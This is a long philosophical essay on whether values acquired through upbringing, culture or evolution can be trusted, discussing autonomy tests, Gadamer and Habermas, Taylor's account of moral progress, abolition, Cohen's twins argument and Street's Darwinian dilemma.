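The tests explain fairly well what is wrong in Elsa's case. But Abdul and Bruce get the same result on every test, because their histories differ only in where they start and finish, and the tests concern what happened in between. If Bruce had joined a group of men who mocked him until he agreed with them, his change would fail several of the tests. Abdul's change would fail them too if a group of students had mocked him out of his old view.

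Natalie Stoljar's account would distinguish between the men because it makes autonomy depend partly on what people come to believe. She argues that women who act on false and oppressive norms they have internalised are not autonomous. If the same is true of men, Bruce's approval of honour killing would mean that he is not autonomous. Killmister objects that this account builds the absence of oppressive socialisation into the definition of autonomy without explaining how accepting such a norm makes a person less self-governing.

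Knutzen's appeal to genuine reasons would also separate moral reflection from enculturation, if there are genuine reasons against killing one's daughter and none in favour. Nearly everyone who reads about Bruce thinks this is so. But Bruce has spent a year collecting what he takes to be reasons, and someone would have to argue with him about honour killing to show that they are not genuine.

### The values nobody chose

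All these tests are easiest to apply to someone who already has values and acquires a new one. A baby has no earlier values by which to accept or reject her first ones. So if a value were a person's own only when she had accepted it on the basis of values that were already her own, nobody would have values of their own.

The philosopher Robert Noggle thinks this regress has to end in a self that the child did not create. On his view, early influences do not violate a child's self, because she doesn't have one yet, and her self first consists of the values they leave behind. This explains why Julie's parents did her no wrong. But it also seems to excuse parents who teach a daughter, before she has a self, that she deserves to die if she disgraces them.

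Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers treat early childhood as a separate stage and judge teaching at that stage by its effect on the person the child will become. Parents have to instil some values and habits of thought, because without them the child could never be responsible for what she does. Such teaching becomes indoctrination when it prevents her from becoming responsible later. Killmister takes a clear case from Mele, in which parents describe hell so vividly that their child can never question whether God exists. Parents who make a toddler share her toys also ignore her opinion, but this isn't indoctrination, because at twenty she can still decide for herself how generous to be.

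This seems a better standard than consent, which no toddler can give. But it oddly implies that the village educated Abdul, to the extent that his upbringing left him able to think about honour killing and reject it. This is less odd given that the standard concerns how the adults taught him, not whether what they taught was true.

Another philosopher, Michael McKenna, thinks the values small children start with are "just dumb luck". He infers that how they came by those values makes no difference to their first responsible actions, though what the values are may matter. Mele disagrees. He imagines Mickey, a very nice little boy about to become responsible for his actions. Overnight, manipulators replace his values with those of a little rascal, and the next morning he gleefully does something unkind. Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame Mickey, even though he was not responsible for his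 earlier niceness either.

Part of Mele's explanation is that Mickey had already learned from some of the consequences of his behaviour and adjusted it. He had a little control over his values, though not yet enough for moral responsibility. This suggests that reflection does not begin at any particular age. A three-year-old girl who stops biting because her friend no longer wants to play with her is doing something a little like what Luca did, but with far fewer values to draw on.

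### Whether the tests are circular

To apply any of these tests, or to pass most of them, a person needs capacities that someone taught her. Brandt's patient has to care about logic and evidence, and relies on the science of a particular society. Mele's conditions presuppose skills of judgement that a manipulator could bypass. Under Christman's test, whether a value's origin alienates a person depends on what she has learned to object to. For example, a woman brought up to revere her elders may be reassured to hear that a value came from them. Daniel has to believe that he is allowed to give up, and the people in Williams's example have to think that one may question an instructor.

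This doesn't show that the tests are worthless. Most people learn to count from their parents, which is no reason to distrust their sums. There would be a problem if the only evidence for a capacity were the word of whoever instilled it. Aytac notes that many philosophers distinguish benign circles from malignant ones, in which a person has reason to doubt the source she is relying on. Nobody can check her memory without eventually relying on it, and that circle is usually benign. Williams's instructors are different because they have an obvious interest in being believed.

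By this standard, teaching a child to ask for reasons is mostly benign, because she can use the lesson to question the people who taught it. If Julie's parents had also told her that girls can't do mathematics, her respect for evidence could have led her to reject the idea. A cult might claim to teach its members discernment, but if discernment means agreeing with the leader, they can never use it to conclude that he is wrong. A useful test of any capacity for reflection is therefore whether people could use it to reach conclusions that those who taught it would dislike.

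A capacity that could produce such a verdict may still fail to, as Huck's ability to reason did. Somebody also taught people the judgement they use to decide whether a source is suspect. This is circular, but not viciously so, because people who reason this way can discover that they were wrong, though whether they do depends a good deal on what else they learned.

### A difference of degree

Like the LessWrong commenter, Ammann allows for differences of degree. Killmister develops a graded view in the most detail. Instead of asking whether a person is autonomous, Killmister asks how well she does on five dimensions:

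1. How much she knows about the relevant facts.
2. How well she knows her own values and which matter most to her.
3. How fully she would endorse those values if she knew their history and the relevant facts.
4. How accurately her intentions reflect them.
5. How far she succeeds in doing what she intends.

The fifth has little to do with how people acquire values, but the others help explain how an upbringing can damage reflection. It can do so directly, as when a cult teaches its members that their leader is a god. It can also undermine trust, even without teaching any false values. If Abdul's sister has always heard that women are irrational, she may know every relevant fact and still not dare to draw a conclusion. Somebody raised to distrust all doctors will lack information she needs when she falls ill.

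A difference of degree can serve many of the purposes for which people wanted a boundary. Daniel has more reason than Elsa to regard his love of jazz as a discovery, even though Finley falls between them. The commenter's rule also becomes more plausible if reflection makes a value safer but not completely safe. A value that does badly on several tests isn't necessarily wrong, but it is a good one to re-examine first.

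Treating the distinction as a matter of degree also gives the woman using Pettigrew's rule a reason to weight the self that the grass-counting pill would create less than the mother she might become. The pill bypasses her judgement, she can't change course after swallowing it, and a similar pill could presumably have made her love anything. Becoming a mother is partly like this, since hormones contribute to the change and she can't go back. But she would also get to know a particular child and think about what he needs, so it is reasonable to give the mother more weight, though it is hard to say how much.

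Killmister also suggests that different purposes call for different levels of autonomy. A court might reasonably want strong evidence before removing Elsa from the cult against her will, but much less before stopping the cult from drugging new recruits.

However, the dimensions can conflict, and Killmister gives no scale for combining them. After a hundred videos, Finley may know more about jazz than Daniel, though Daniel played a larger part in coming to love it. Which of them did better depends on how much each dimension matters, and people will judge that by their current values, as they do when they set the weights in reflective equilibrium.

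A graded view also doesn't always separate Abdul from Bruce. Killmister discusses a related problem with Meredith, who gets the same remark from her partner as Julie and decides to have breast implants. Suppose Meredith wrongly believes that her decision has nothing to do with patriarchal norms. Killmister thinks this mistake makes her less autonomous if she is committed to opposing such norms, or more generally to acting justly, because it prevents her from acting on her own values.

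By the same reasoning, Bruce is less autonomous than Abdul if he cares about fairness but has overlooked that families kill daughters for things they forgive in sons. Somebody could then correct him using a value he already holds, which is how Luca gave up the honour rule. If Bruce has no such value, he can do as well as Abdul on all five dimensions.

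## Judging moral change from inside a tradition

Even if Bruce has no value that counts against honour killing, the people around him in England do, and they can at least tell him he is wrong. A whole society can compare itself only with foreigners and its own ancestors, and it judges both by its current values.

This can make a society's history look like progress even when it isn't. Suppose a society's view on some question is a number $v$ that takes a random step up or down each generation, with no tendency to go anywhere in particular. If $\sigma^2$ is the average squared size of a step, the expected squared distance between the view of generation $T$ and that of an earlier generation $t$ is

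$$\mathbb{E}\left[(v_T - v_t)^2\right] = \sigma^2\,(T - t)$$

So people in generation $T$ will usually find that their grandparents were further from the truth, as they see it, than their parents were, and their great-grandparents further still. To them, the past looks like a long approach to the correct view, although the number representing their society's values only wandered. Their grandchildren will see the same pattern, but leading to their own, different values. A society that was really learning would look much the same to its members.

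An essay in The Philosopher raises a difficulty for anyone who says that slavery was always wrong and that people have now found this out. Some of those who accepted slavery were reflective and had the same basic emotions as people today, and they had justifications for their view, as we do for ours. Moral opinions have also changed in ways that nobody foresaw, so today's may change too.

### Gadamer and Habermas

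In *Truth and Method* (1960), the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer argued that nobody can understand anything without inherited assumptions. He called these prejudices, in the old sense of judgements made in advance. Somebody reading an eighteenth-century letter, for example, assumes that the writer meant something coherent and perhaps knew things she doesn't. When the letter doesn't fit her expectations, she notices her assumption and can revise it. Gadamer thought that some prejudices are true, and that Enlightenment thinkers who wanted to do without any had a "prejudice against prejudices" (quoted in Art and Popular Culture's *Hans-Georg Gadamer*). He also defended deferring to authority as a use of reason. A patient who follows her doctor's advice, for example, has judged that the doctor knows more than she does.

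Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher and social theorist, agreed with Gadamer that people always start from within a tradition, as First Things' *Habermas on Gadamer* explains. But he thought Gadamer underestimated what reflection can do. A pupil accepts what his teacher says partly because the teacher can reward and punish him. As an adult, he can see how he came to accept it and keep only what he finds good reasons for.

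Habermas also doubted that people had ever freely agreed to their traditions. According to Ribeiro's *Hermenêutica, crítica da ideologia e reconstrução*, he saw tradition as a distorted form of communication and thought that detecting the distortion requires a sociological study of the present. People inside the tradition may not notice the distortion, because power has shaped the language they would use to complain. Habermas compared the social critic to a psychoanalyst, who helps patients see motives they have hidden from themselves.

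Gadamer replied that a patient goes to a psychoanalyst voluntarily. A critic who treats his fellow citizens as patients does so without being asked, and they could just as well diagnose him. The critic's ideal of freeing people from unexamined authority is also part of a tradition, that of the Enlightenment.

Habermas looked for rules of argument that transcend any tradition, such as that nobody affected may be shut out of the discussion and nobody may use force to win it. He thought that anyone who seriously argues already accepts such rules, because someone who wins by silencing others has not convinced anyone. First Things notes that it is difficult to specify the rules and show that they bind everyone. A slaveholder could argue honestly with other planters and just give orders to his slaves. The rule against shutting out anyone affected forbids this, but it assumes that he owes his slaves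 reasons, which was a large part of what he and his opponents disagreed about.

*The traditional context of critique* (Love of All Wisdom, 2016) argues that Gadamer is more convincing, though its sympathies are mostly with Habermas, because people cannot ultimately reject tradition. That seems right if it means that they cannot reject all of it at once, just as the sailors on Neurath's ship cannot rebuild the whole ship at once. But Habermas's argument only requires that people can reject any particular part, and Gadamer's reader does something like that with her assumption about the letter. British abolitionists appealed to scripture and English liberty to oppose slavery, although the tradition that gave them both had long accepted slavery. Neither philosopher's argument settles how to tell whether rejecting a given part of a tradition was an improvement.

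### Taylor's test

The philosopher Charles Taylor, in *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989), suggests a way to judge moral change without standing outside every tradition. He thinks people become moral sceptics because they expect an argument to supply criteria, meaning considerations that both sides must accept and that are enough to show who is right. Deep moral disputes seldom have such criteria. Taylor proposes looking instead at the move from one outlook to the other.

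He takes one example from science. Aristotelians believed that nothing moves unless something is moving it, so they couldn't explain why a cannonball keeps going after it leaves the cannon. They knew this was a problem and looked in vain for whatever was pushing it. Later theories, on which continued motion needs no explanation, accounted for both the cannonball and the Aristotelians' failure to explain it. The Aristotelians could offer no similar account of their rivals.

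Another example is Pete, who screams at his parents, is arrogant with his younger siblings, and constantly feels cheated. He comes to see that he has been confusedly assuming his family owes him more because he is the eldest. He would never have agreed to that principle if he had seen it clearly, and he drops it. Taylor thinks Pete can be confident that he has improved without first proving his new view correct, because he knows he reached it by clearing up a confusion.

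Taylor treats these as different forms of argument. With the cannonball, the later theory can explain the earlier one and not the reverse. With Pete, the step itself is one that reduces error. Together they suggest a stricter test for a change from outlook X to outlook Y:

1. To show that the change is a gain, one has to show only that Y is better than X, not that Y is correct.
2. A change counts as a gain if it removes an error that people who hold X could recognise, such as a contradiction, a confusion, or the neglect of something they cannot deny is important.
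3. If the change from Y back to X would also remove an error that people who hold Y could recognise, the test doesn't favour either outlook.
4. The change from X to Y removes such an error, and the reverse change removes none.
5. So the change from X to Y is a gain.

Taylor is hopeful about such arguments because he thinks few people hold terrible views clearly and wholeheartedly. Even the Nazis did not openly reject the ban on murder. They claimed that their victims were not really of the same species or had committed dreadful crimes, and such excuses can be refuted.

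Taylor also considers honour killing among Berber tribesmen who, on one account, may be obliged to kill a kinswoman who has lost her honour. If they treat honour as ultimate and dismiss foreigners' ideas of it as depraved, no argument will persuade them. But if they notice that honour means different things elsewhere, and has to fit with what God demands, they can start to ask what true honour is. Taylor admits that getting people to this point may take more than argument, as it did with Luca, who needed to hear about the town across the valley.

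### Slavery and its excuses

Taylor's account fits part of the history of slavery well, though he doesn't discuss it. One justification for slavery in the Americas, dating back to Roman law, was that the slaves were captives from a just war. Their captors could have killed them, so enslaving them counted as sparing their lives. In Asterisk's interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown says that in the middle of the eighteenth century people began to see this as ridiculous and a convenient fiction.

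A planter who defends slavery on the ground that his slaves were captured in war has already conceded that enslaving somebody needs a justification. If he learns that raiders seized many of them to sell, and realizes that the children born on his plantation have never been in a war, then by his own standard he has no right to keep any of these people. An abolitionist could adopt the planter's old view only by forgetting or disbelieving these facts, so the reverse change would not correct an error.

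This does not take the planter as far as abolition, though. He could conclude that people may enslave only genuine prisoners of war. He could also find a new excuse, such as that Africans are naturally inferior or that the colony would starve without slaves. Taylor expects this. He thinks that once people can imagine treating everyone with equal respect, the argument becomes a dispute over a series of claims beginning "if only" or "but unfortunately", and someone has to answer each in turn.

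Worse, people have moved in the opposite direction and said they were correcting an error. In 1861 Alexander Stephens, the vice-president of the Confederacy, said that Thomas Jefferson and most other leading statesmen of Jefferson's time had considered slavery wrong in principle because they assumed the races were equal. "This was an error," Stephens said, and claimed that the Confederacy had corrected it.

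Taylor can answer that the error was Stephens's own, because his beliefs about the races were false. That is a good answer, but it depends on evidence about what people of different races can do. It can't depend on how either side would describe the change, because Stephens was as confident as Pete that he had left a confusion behind.

### When both directions look like gains

If neither side has its facts wrong, the test may not favour either. Nickel describes a shift from valuing chastity and fidelity to valuing sexual freedom and expression. People's need for consistency and their rejection of oppressive systems created some of the pressure for this shift. Women's work in wartime, the contraceptive pill and religion's loss of authority added pressure from outside.

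Suppose Margaret grew up with the older values. She notices that her town shuns unmarried mothers but still invites the fathers to dinner. Because she cares about fairness, she gives up the values behind this double standard. Her granddaughter Zoe grows up with the newer values. After a few years, Zoe sees that she has been treating her promises as provisional and has paid little attention to how much this hurts people. She has always cared about not hurting people, so she comes to value fidelity and some of the restraint that Margaret abandoned. Each woman has corrected a fault by a standard she already had.

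Heng (2024) argues in *Moral change* that living by some moral values involves neglecting or sacrificing others that conflict with them, and that people don't usually anticipate the trouble this causes. Taylor partly agrees. He thinks people almost certainly lose some goods of earlier ways of life when they gain universal rights.

He could advise Margaret and Zoe to look for a third outlook that combines fairness with fidelity, since on his account a gain never has to be final. That would often be good advice, but some goods exclude each other. For example, people in a village where nobody is ever lonely also never get left alone, and someone choosing between that village and a city will rely on her current values to decide which loss is worse.

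It also matters whose change we are judging. Nickel points out that many African Americans did not go through the shift from chastity to sexual freedom as the usual story describes. They had only recently regained control over having children after slavery, and that control was still tenuous. The new ways of limiting births included forced sterilisation. The change that corrected an injustice for Margaret may therefore have looked to some of them like a return to an earlier injustice.

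### Whether "error" is neutral

Some of the errors on Taylor's list, such as contradictions and false beliefs about who fought in which war, are errors whatever anyone cares about, so they can be defined without the later outlook's values. Neglect can't be defined this way, because to say that Margaret's town neglected its unmarried mothers, one has to think that what happened to them was relevant.

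Taylor tries to take this standard from the earlier outlook by counting only considerations that the person "cannot lucidly repudiate". If this meant only considerations the person does not in fact repudiate, Bruce could escape any argument by repudiating it. So the standard depends heavily on who counts as lucid. Suppose Pete comes from a farming family in which the eldest son inherits everything, and he openly believes the eldest deserves more. A social worker who talks him out of this has changed his principles, since he was not confused about anything. Or suppose a woman resents doing all the housework, and a counsellor persuades her that she has been confusing tiredness with injustice. She will describe the change much as Pete does. Anyone who says the counsellor misled her is relying on a view about how housework should be divided.

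Taylor also appeals to a sense that human beings are especially important, which he thinks every culture shares. He suggests that doctrines calling for more respect for individuals have repeatedly attracted people, often without conquest, as Buddhism did in India and Christianity around the Mediterranean. But he acknowledges that a culture can express the same sense by treating humans as proper food for the gods. And a doctrine can attract people without being an improvement, as Taylor seems to recognise when he says that we can't conclude anything about reason from its appeal alone.

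Taylor's examples differ from the history of societies in another way. Pete held both the old view and the new one, but Kiley and Vaisey think most changes in public opinion happen as younger generations replace older ones. A slaveholder's great-granddaughter who never thought slavery acceptable has not removed an error from her own thinking. Taylor can say that an argument may justify a change it didn't cause. That seems right, but then people need to find the argument for each change separately, rather than assume that one exists because their society's views have changed.

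### Hanson on cultural drift

The American economist Robin Hanson thinks that many modern changes in values are merely drift. He treats cultures as evolving somewhat like species. Values that help a community survive tend to spread, because communities without them shrink or copy their neighbours. This process requires many separate cultures, strong pressures on them, and change slow enough for selection to keep up. Hanson argues that all three conditions have weakened in the last few centuries. Local peasant cultures have merged into national ones, and elites around the world now copy one another. Fewer communities die out from famine, disease or war, and both living conditions and values change faster. He concludes that selection now does little to correct changes in values.

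His main evidence is that birth rates are falling, and people in most rich countries are having too few children to replace themselves. According to a reader's restatement on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he also argues that people knew the arguments for the new values long before they adopted them. If so, the arguments alone can't explain why values changed when they did.

Birth rates are evidence that something in modern life discourages people from having children, but they are weak evidence about whether attitudes to slavery or torture have drifted too. The point about old arguments is stronger, although the same reader has a reasonable answer. People may accept an argument only once their circumstances make it practical. It is easier to agree that slavery is bad than to abolish it when a whole society depends on it, and Americans had a machine for cleaning cotton about a century and a half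 before they had one for picking it. Another reader doubts that moral change is random, because elites gain prestige by expressing values that already appeal to people, but adds that nobody controls it and there is no guarantee it leads in the right direction.

In *You Are Not Your Values*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares values to clothes. People may identify strongly with what they are wearing, but they can change clothes if they find a big stain. He says people can likewise examine how they learned their values from others, and how those others learned them, and look for replacements if that process turns out to be badly broken. A commenter objected that "broken" and "harmful" already express values, and that someone whose values are defective in a way she doesn't care about has no reason to change them.

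Hanson has a partial answer. Most people care whether their community survives, so if their other values threaten it, those values are defective by the people's own standards. But some people care about this less than others. The Shakers, a Christian sect whose members gave up sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have a handful. By Hanson's evolutionary standard, their values failed. A Shaker might reply that the sect had lived as God wished and had never aimed to keep up its numbers. The comparison with clothes hides this disagreement, because a man replacing a coat chooses the new one using tastes that were never part of the old one.

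### Consistency reasoning and abolition

The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar give reasoning a larger role in moral change. In what they call consistency reasoning, a person notices that she has judged two cases differently even though she sees no morally relevant difference between them. She then revises whichever judgement is less tenable. Unlike in reflective equilibrium, she doesn't need to find a principle that covers both cases.

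Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, describe someone who thinks cruelty to dogs is wrong but eats meat from factory farms. When a friend points out the similarity, he replies that dogs are intelligent, and she tells him a story about how intelligent pigs are. They think similar reasoning contributed to the growing acceptance of gay people, as many heterosexuals discovered that a relative or friend they admired was gay, and then found no relevant difference between that person and gay strangers. Campbell and Kumar argue that better factual knowledge tends to make such reasoning more inclusive, because it removes the supposed differences that people use to justify treating others worse.

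But consistency alone doesn't determine which of two conflicting judgements a person should give up. In the 1850s the Virginian writer George Fitzhugh argued that free labourers in factories were worse off than slaves on plantations. An abolitionist might have inferred that factory owners should treat their workers better, but Fitzhugh inferred that slavery would be good for many white workers too. He gave up the judgement he found less tenable given his other values.

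Kumar and May also cite experiments on the trolley cases, in which people who first judge it wrong to push the man off the footbridge are then more likely to condemn diverting the trolley. Critics of reflective equilibrium treat such order effects as a weakness in human judgement, whereas Kumar and May think they arise because people are trying to treat like cases alike. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, argue that other explanations fit the results at least as well, and that in one study the order shifted ratings by only about half a point on a seven-point scale. Small changes could add up if they lasted and people reasoned often, but Rehren and Blunden know of no research that shows either.

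Abolition is a harder test. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah points out that the arguments against slavery were well known long before it ended. Nigel Pleasants thinks they became effective only once wage labour offered an alternative. Kumar and May reply that moral reasoning is slow, partly unconscious and mostly social, so an argument may take many years to have an effect. They add that learning about an alternative is part of reasoning, because it answers the objection that society can't do without slaves. This is persuasive, and it describes what the town across the valley did for Luca. But it makes their claim harder to test, because almost any cause of abolition that people knew about could count as part of their reasoning.

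To show that reasoning about new facts directly turned large numbers of people against slavery, Rehren and Blunden argue, one would need evidence of at least three things:

- The people who learned the facts were the same people who changed their minds.
- They learned the facts first.
- Nothing else, such as growing prosperity or pressure to conform, caused both changes.

Nobody interviewed eighteenth-century Britons repeatedly about slavery, so this evidence doesn't exist. Even if it did, sympathy could have caused the change that Campbell and Kumar attribute to consistency. Rehren and Blunden conclude that we have no idea whether moral reasoning directly causes moral progress. Their criticism still allows that a few people, such as the early Quaker abolitionists, reasoned their way to the new view and that most others adopted it for different reasons.

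Brown, interviewed on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, doesn't think abolition was inevitable. This alone doesn't count against the abolitionists' reasons, since Luca would have been wrong about the other town even without ever hearing about it. But if Brown is right, slavery could have survived to the present even with the same arguments available. People in that world would also judge the past by their own values, and might be glad that their ancestors had ignored the Quakers.

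## Whether the accidental origin of values undermines them

If slavery could have survived to the present, someone who condemns it today might have defended it had history gone a little differently. People often try to end an argument with this kind of point, telling an opponent that she only thinks what she does because of where she grew up. It isn't obvious what follows from this. She would also have spoken another language if she had grown up elsewhere, and that is no criticism of her English. But she thinks defenders of slavery were mistaken, and she doesn't think that about people who speak Portuguese.

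### Cohen's argument

G. A. Cohen, who raised the case of the Mafioso against Korsgaard, had a personal interest in the problem. He grew up in a communist family in the working-class Jewish part of Montreal, and was still a committed egalitarian decades later. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, he imagines identical twins who grow up in different homes, one as a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic. When they meet at twenty, each has already heard the other's arguments and knows how to answer them. But each realises that if they had swapped homes, they would almost certainly have swapped faiths.

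Cohen thinks this should make it harder for them to hold on to the beliefs that divide them. They can keep the beliefs they share, though meeting a third sister who is Jewish and a fourth who is an atheist would challenge those too. He thinks people without a twin should be just as troubled by an imaginary one with a plausible history. He would be disturbed to discover that he had a twin who grew up in a politically moderate household and accepted some inequality, even if the twin had no argument that Cohen hadn't heard.

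His argument has three premises:

1. It is irrational to believe one thing rather than another if you know that you have no good reason to prefer it.
2. You have no good reason to prefer it if you cannot justifiably think that your grounds are better than other people's grounds for the rival belief.
3. Many people who keep the beliefs they grew up with can come to see that upbringing, and not better grounds, explains why they hold these beliefs and not the rival ones.
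4. So these beliefs are irrational.

Cohen accepts that both twins have reflected on their faiths and found grounds for them, but he thinks their upbringing explains why their faiths differ. The argument therefore doesn't undermine most scientific beliefs. Someone raised among people who thought the earth was flat might think so too, but a person who believes it is round can point to overwhelming evidence.

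Cohen uses an example from his own education to argue that the problem can't be blamed on religion and politics attracting irrational people. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate work in philosophy, mainly because Europe seemed more exciting than Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to distinguish analytic truths, which are true just because of what the words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), from synthetic ones, which are not. A year later he read an article by the Harvard philosopher W. V. Quine, who denied that the distinction exists. Cohen worked hard at Quine's arguments and decided they failed.

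But philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly agreed with Quine, and Cohen couldn't believe that this was a coincidence. In some sense, he believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and studying there is no evidence for it. He thought people at Oxford had probably heard a deeper case for the distinction, but people at Harvard had presumably heard an equally deep case against it.

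Cohen wasn't sure that his argument was sound, but he couldn't easily see what was wrong with it.

### Luck and reasons

In a reply also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, Boot rejects premise 3 because people who have thought about their beliefs usually consider their grounds better than their opponents', even if they can't prove it. Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein, for example, disagreed about the nature of physical reality, and neither was irrational for lacking a conclusive argument. Boot also distinguishes the upbringing that first caused a belief from the arguments that may sustain it now.

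That is a good answer to anyone who thinks a belief with an accidental origin must be groundless. It is less effective against Cohen, because both twins sustain their beliefs with arguments. Boot also accepts that people's ways of reflecting come partly from their upbringing, so thinking longer may not bring the twins closer to agreement.

*Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008), a blog post on the Oxford example, argues that the example needs more detail before it can support any conclusion. If the Harvard philosophers' reasons are, considered impartially, as strong as Cohen's, and each side just knows its own reasons better, then Cohen has reason to doubt his belief. But the fact that he would have agreed with Quine if he had gone to Harvard doesn't show that the reasons are equally strong.

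A person may be lucky to have had an upbringing that gave her good reasons for her values, but they are still good reasons. Suppose Marta's flat overlooks a crossroads, and from her window she saw a van hit a cyclist. If she had rented a flat across town, she would have believed the driver's story in the newspaper. She was lucky to be at that window, but she isn't guessing about what happened. Cohen saw that to keep his belief, he had to think he was lucky to have gone to Oxford, and he added, "Maybe I am lucky that I did anyway."

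But his rival at Harvard can say the same. Marta can do better, because she can point out that people across town couldn't see the crossroads, which explains why they are wrong without assuming that she is right about the van. Opponents of slavery can often do something similar by pointing to the false beliefs that many of its defenders relied on. Cohen has a harder task with his imaginary twin, who has read the same books and knows the same facts about poverty. He could say that a comfortable childhood made his twin complacent, but the twin could reply that communist hymns had made Cohen zealous.

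So the argument is strongest when the only fault a person can find in how her rivals reached their view is that they ended up disagreeing with her. Even then, it is unclear what she should do. A philosopher can suspend judgement about analytic truths without much inconvenience, but an egalitarian who suspends judgement about equality still has to decide whether and how to vote, and staying at home may help the side she used to oppose.

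The argument also applies only where people hold rival views. If Daniel's twin had come to love bluegrass instead of jazz, neither would need to think the other mistaken.

### Street's dilemma

Cohen compares people whose upbringings differed, while the American philosopher Sharon Street considers an influence that everybody shares. Her paper *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) starts from the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Nearly everywhere, people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should help those who have helped them. Creatures with the opposite tendencies would have left few descendants.

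Street thinks this influence was indirect. Selection worked on simple tendencies, of a kind chimpanzees seem to share, which later shaped the judgements people could put into words. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might often feel called upon to kill infants that were not theirs, and the mothers might not hold it against them. She is sceptical about the details of her evolutionary account but thinks the outline is sound enough to explore.

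She argues against realism about value, the view that some evaluative truths are independent even of the attitudes people would have after reflection. She asks realists how natural selection is related to these truths.

Suppose a realist says that natural selection's influence on our values is unrelated to the truth about what is valuable. Then letting selection shape our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by an extraordinary coincidence. So on this view, most of our values are probably wrong.

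The realist may object that reflection can correct the values evolution gave people. Street replies that reflecting on values always means assessing some evaluative judgements by others, as premise 2 of the opening argument implies. If selection distorted all the judgements people started with, it also distorted the ones they use to check the others. She compares this to sorting contaminated materials with "contaminated tools".

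A simple model shows what checking can and cannot do. Imagine a house where somebody has set every clock by the same radio signal, which was ten minutes fast. Each clock also has small faults of its own. If $t$ is the true time, $b$ the shared error and $e_i$ the fault peculiar to clock $i$, that clock reads

$$r_i = t + b + e_i$$

and the difference between any two clocks is

$$r_i - r_j = e_i - e_j$$

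Reflective equilibrium tests a person's judgements against each other, so it cannot detect an error that all of them share. Similarly, comparing the clocks in a house can show that one is losing time, but not that they are all ten minutes fast.

The realist can instead say that selection and the independent truths are related, because ancestors who recognised moral truths left more descendants. Parfit suggested that selection might have favoured an ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured long necks in giraffes. Street thinks this is poor science. Parents who judged that they should care for their children left more descendants because they did care for them, whether or not the judgement was true. This simpler explanation also accounts for tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group. A realist can hardly say that people evolved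 this tendency because it was correct.

Street concludes that realism is false. She adds that the dilemma arises for any influence, evolutionary or not, that has shaped a large share of people's values, if the best explanation of how it did so doesn't involve moral truths. Upbringing may well be such an influence.

### How much evolution explains

Shafer-Landau (2012) defends moral realism in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*. He thinks Street's standard would also undermine trust in the senses. We believe that evolution made eyesight fairly reliable because animals that misjudged dangers such as cliffs were less likely to survive, but we know about the cliffs only through our senses. He argues that if we may rely on some perceptions when checking whether perception is reliable, we should also be able to rely on some moral beliefs when checking whether moral beliefs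 are reliable.

Street could point out that an explanation of why animals came to see cliffs has to mention cliffs, whereas her explanation of parental love never mentions its being right. Shafer-Landau answers that the same is true of much else that people claim to know. Numbers don't cause anything, and neither do philosophical truths, including any that Street's own argument depends on. I think this is the best part of his reply, although it shows only that morality shares this problem with mathematics and philosophy, and doesn't explain how anyone comes to know about morality.

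Shafer-Landau also doubts that evolution has influenced everything. The philosopher Richard Joyce compares its effect to a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Someone who learns that she may have taken the pill can no longer trust her belief, even though it is true. Shafer-Landau objects that evolution only inclines people towards certain beliefs and leaves them able to weigh evidence. Abolitionists in the American South overcame very strong cultural pressures, and nobody has shown that evolutionary ones are harder to overcome. He concedes that reflection would not help if evolution had tainted all the evidence people reflect on.

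Some moral beliefs do not seem likely to have helped anyone reproduce. His examples include concern for distant peoples and kindness to small animals. Perhaps these grew out of sympathy, which was useful to our ancestors, but he says critics would have to show this for each belief. If they assume that every moral belief has an evolutionary explanation, their theory becomes untestable.

In the house with the fast clocks, this would be like finding a clock that nobody had set by the signal. It differs from the others by ten minutes, so the owner knows that something is wrong. But she can't tell from the difference alone which clock to trust, and somebody may have set the odd one by another bad signal. Similarly, a woman who cares about distant strangers may have learned to do so at church. The Darwinian worry would then not apply to this value, but the value would have a different accidental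 history, of the kind that worried Cohen.

### The whale's tail

Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, agrees that the usual debunking arguments fail, but thinks a better one succeeds. The usual ones claim that selection favoured useful moral beliefs rather than true ones, whereas Mogensen's relies on accidents in human evolutionary history.

Mogensen uses the example of the whale's tail, which is horizontal, while a fish's is vertical. The horizontal tail gives whales no special advantage in the sea. They have it because they descend from land mammals whose spines flexed up and down when they ran, and natural selection could only modify existing anatomy. If human moral outlooks depend on similar accidents, Mogensen argues, this can be a reason to trust them less. It would be an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to distrust the grounds for a belief but not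 a reason to think the belief false. Learning that someone doctored a piece of evidence is another example.

This makes the argument from evolution more like Cohen's. Intelligent creatures descended from something like lions would be to our species what an imagined twin is to a person. They might think as carefully as we do and still approve of killing stepchildren. As with Cohen's twins, we would have to ask whether their grounds were as good as ours, and we could judge that only by relying on some of our own values.

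The whale also swims well. Its tail is arbitrary but not defective, because it doesn't have to match anything. Whether arbitrary values are defective depends on whether values are supposed to match something, which philosophers dispute.

### Realism

Realists can accept the whole opening argument, because they treat current values as a fallible guide to what is valuable. A woman's verdict on obedience may well depend on whether she reflects at twenty or at sixty, but realists hold that if the verdicts conflict, at most one of them is right.

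A realist could call only true values stable in the sense that matters, because they stay true whether or not anybody holds them. A person's values may last a lifetime and fit together perfectly without being true, like those of the consistent believer in honour killing. So the drawback of realism is that someone could reason flawlessly from her values and still be wrong about nearly everything important, with no way to find out.

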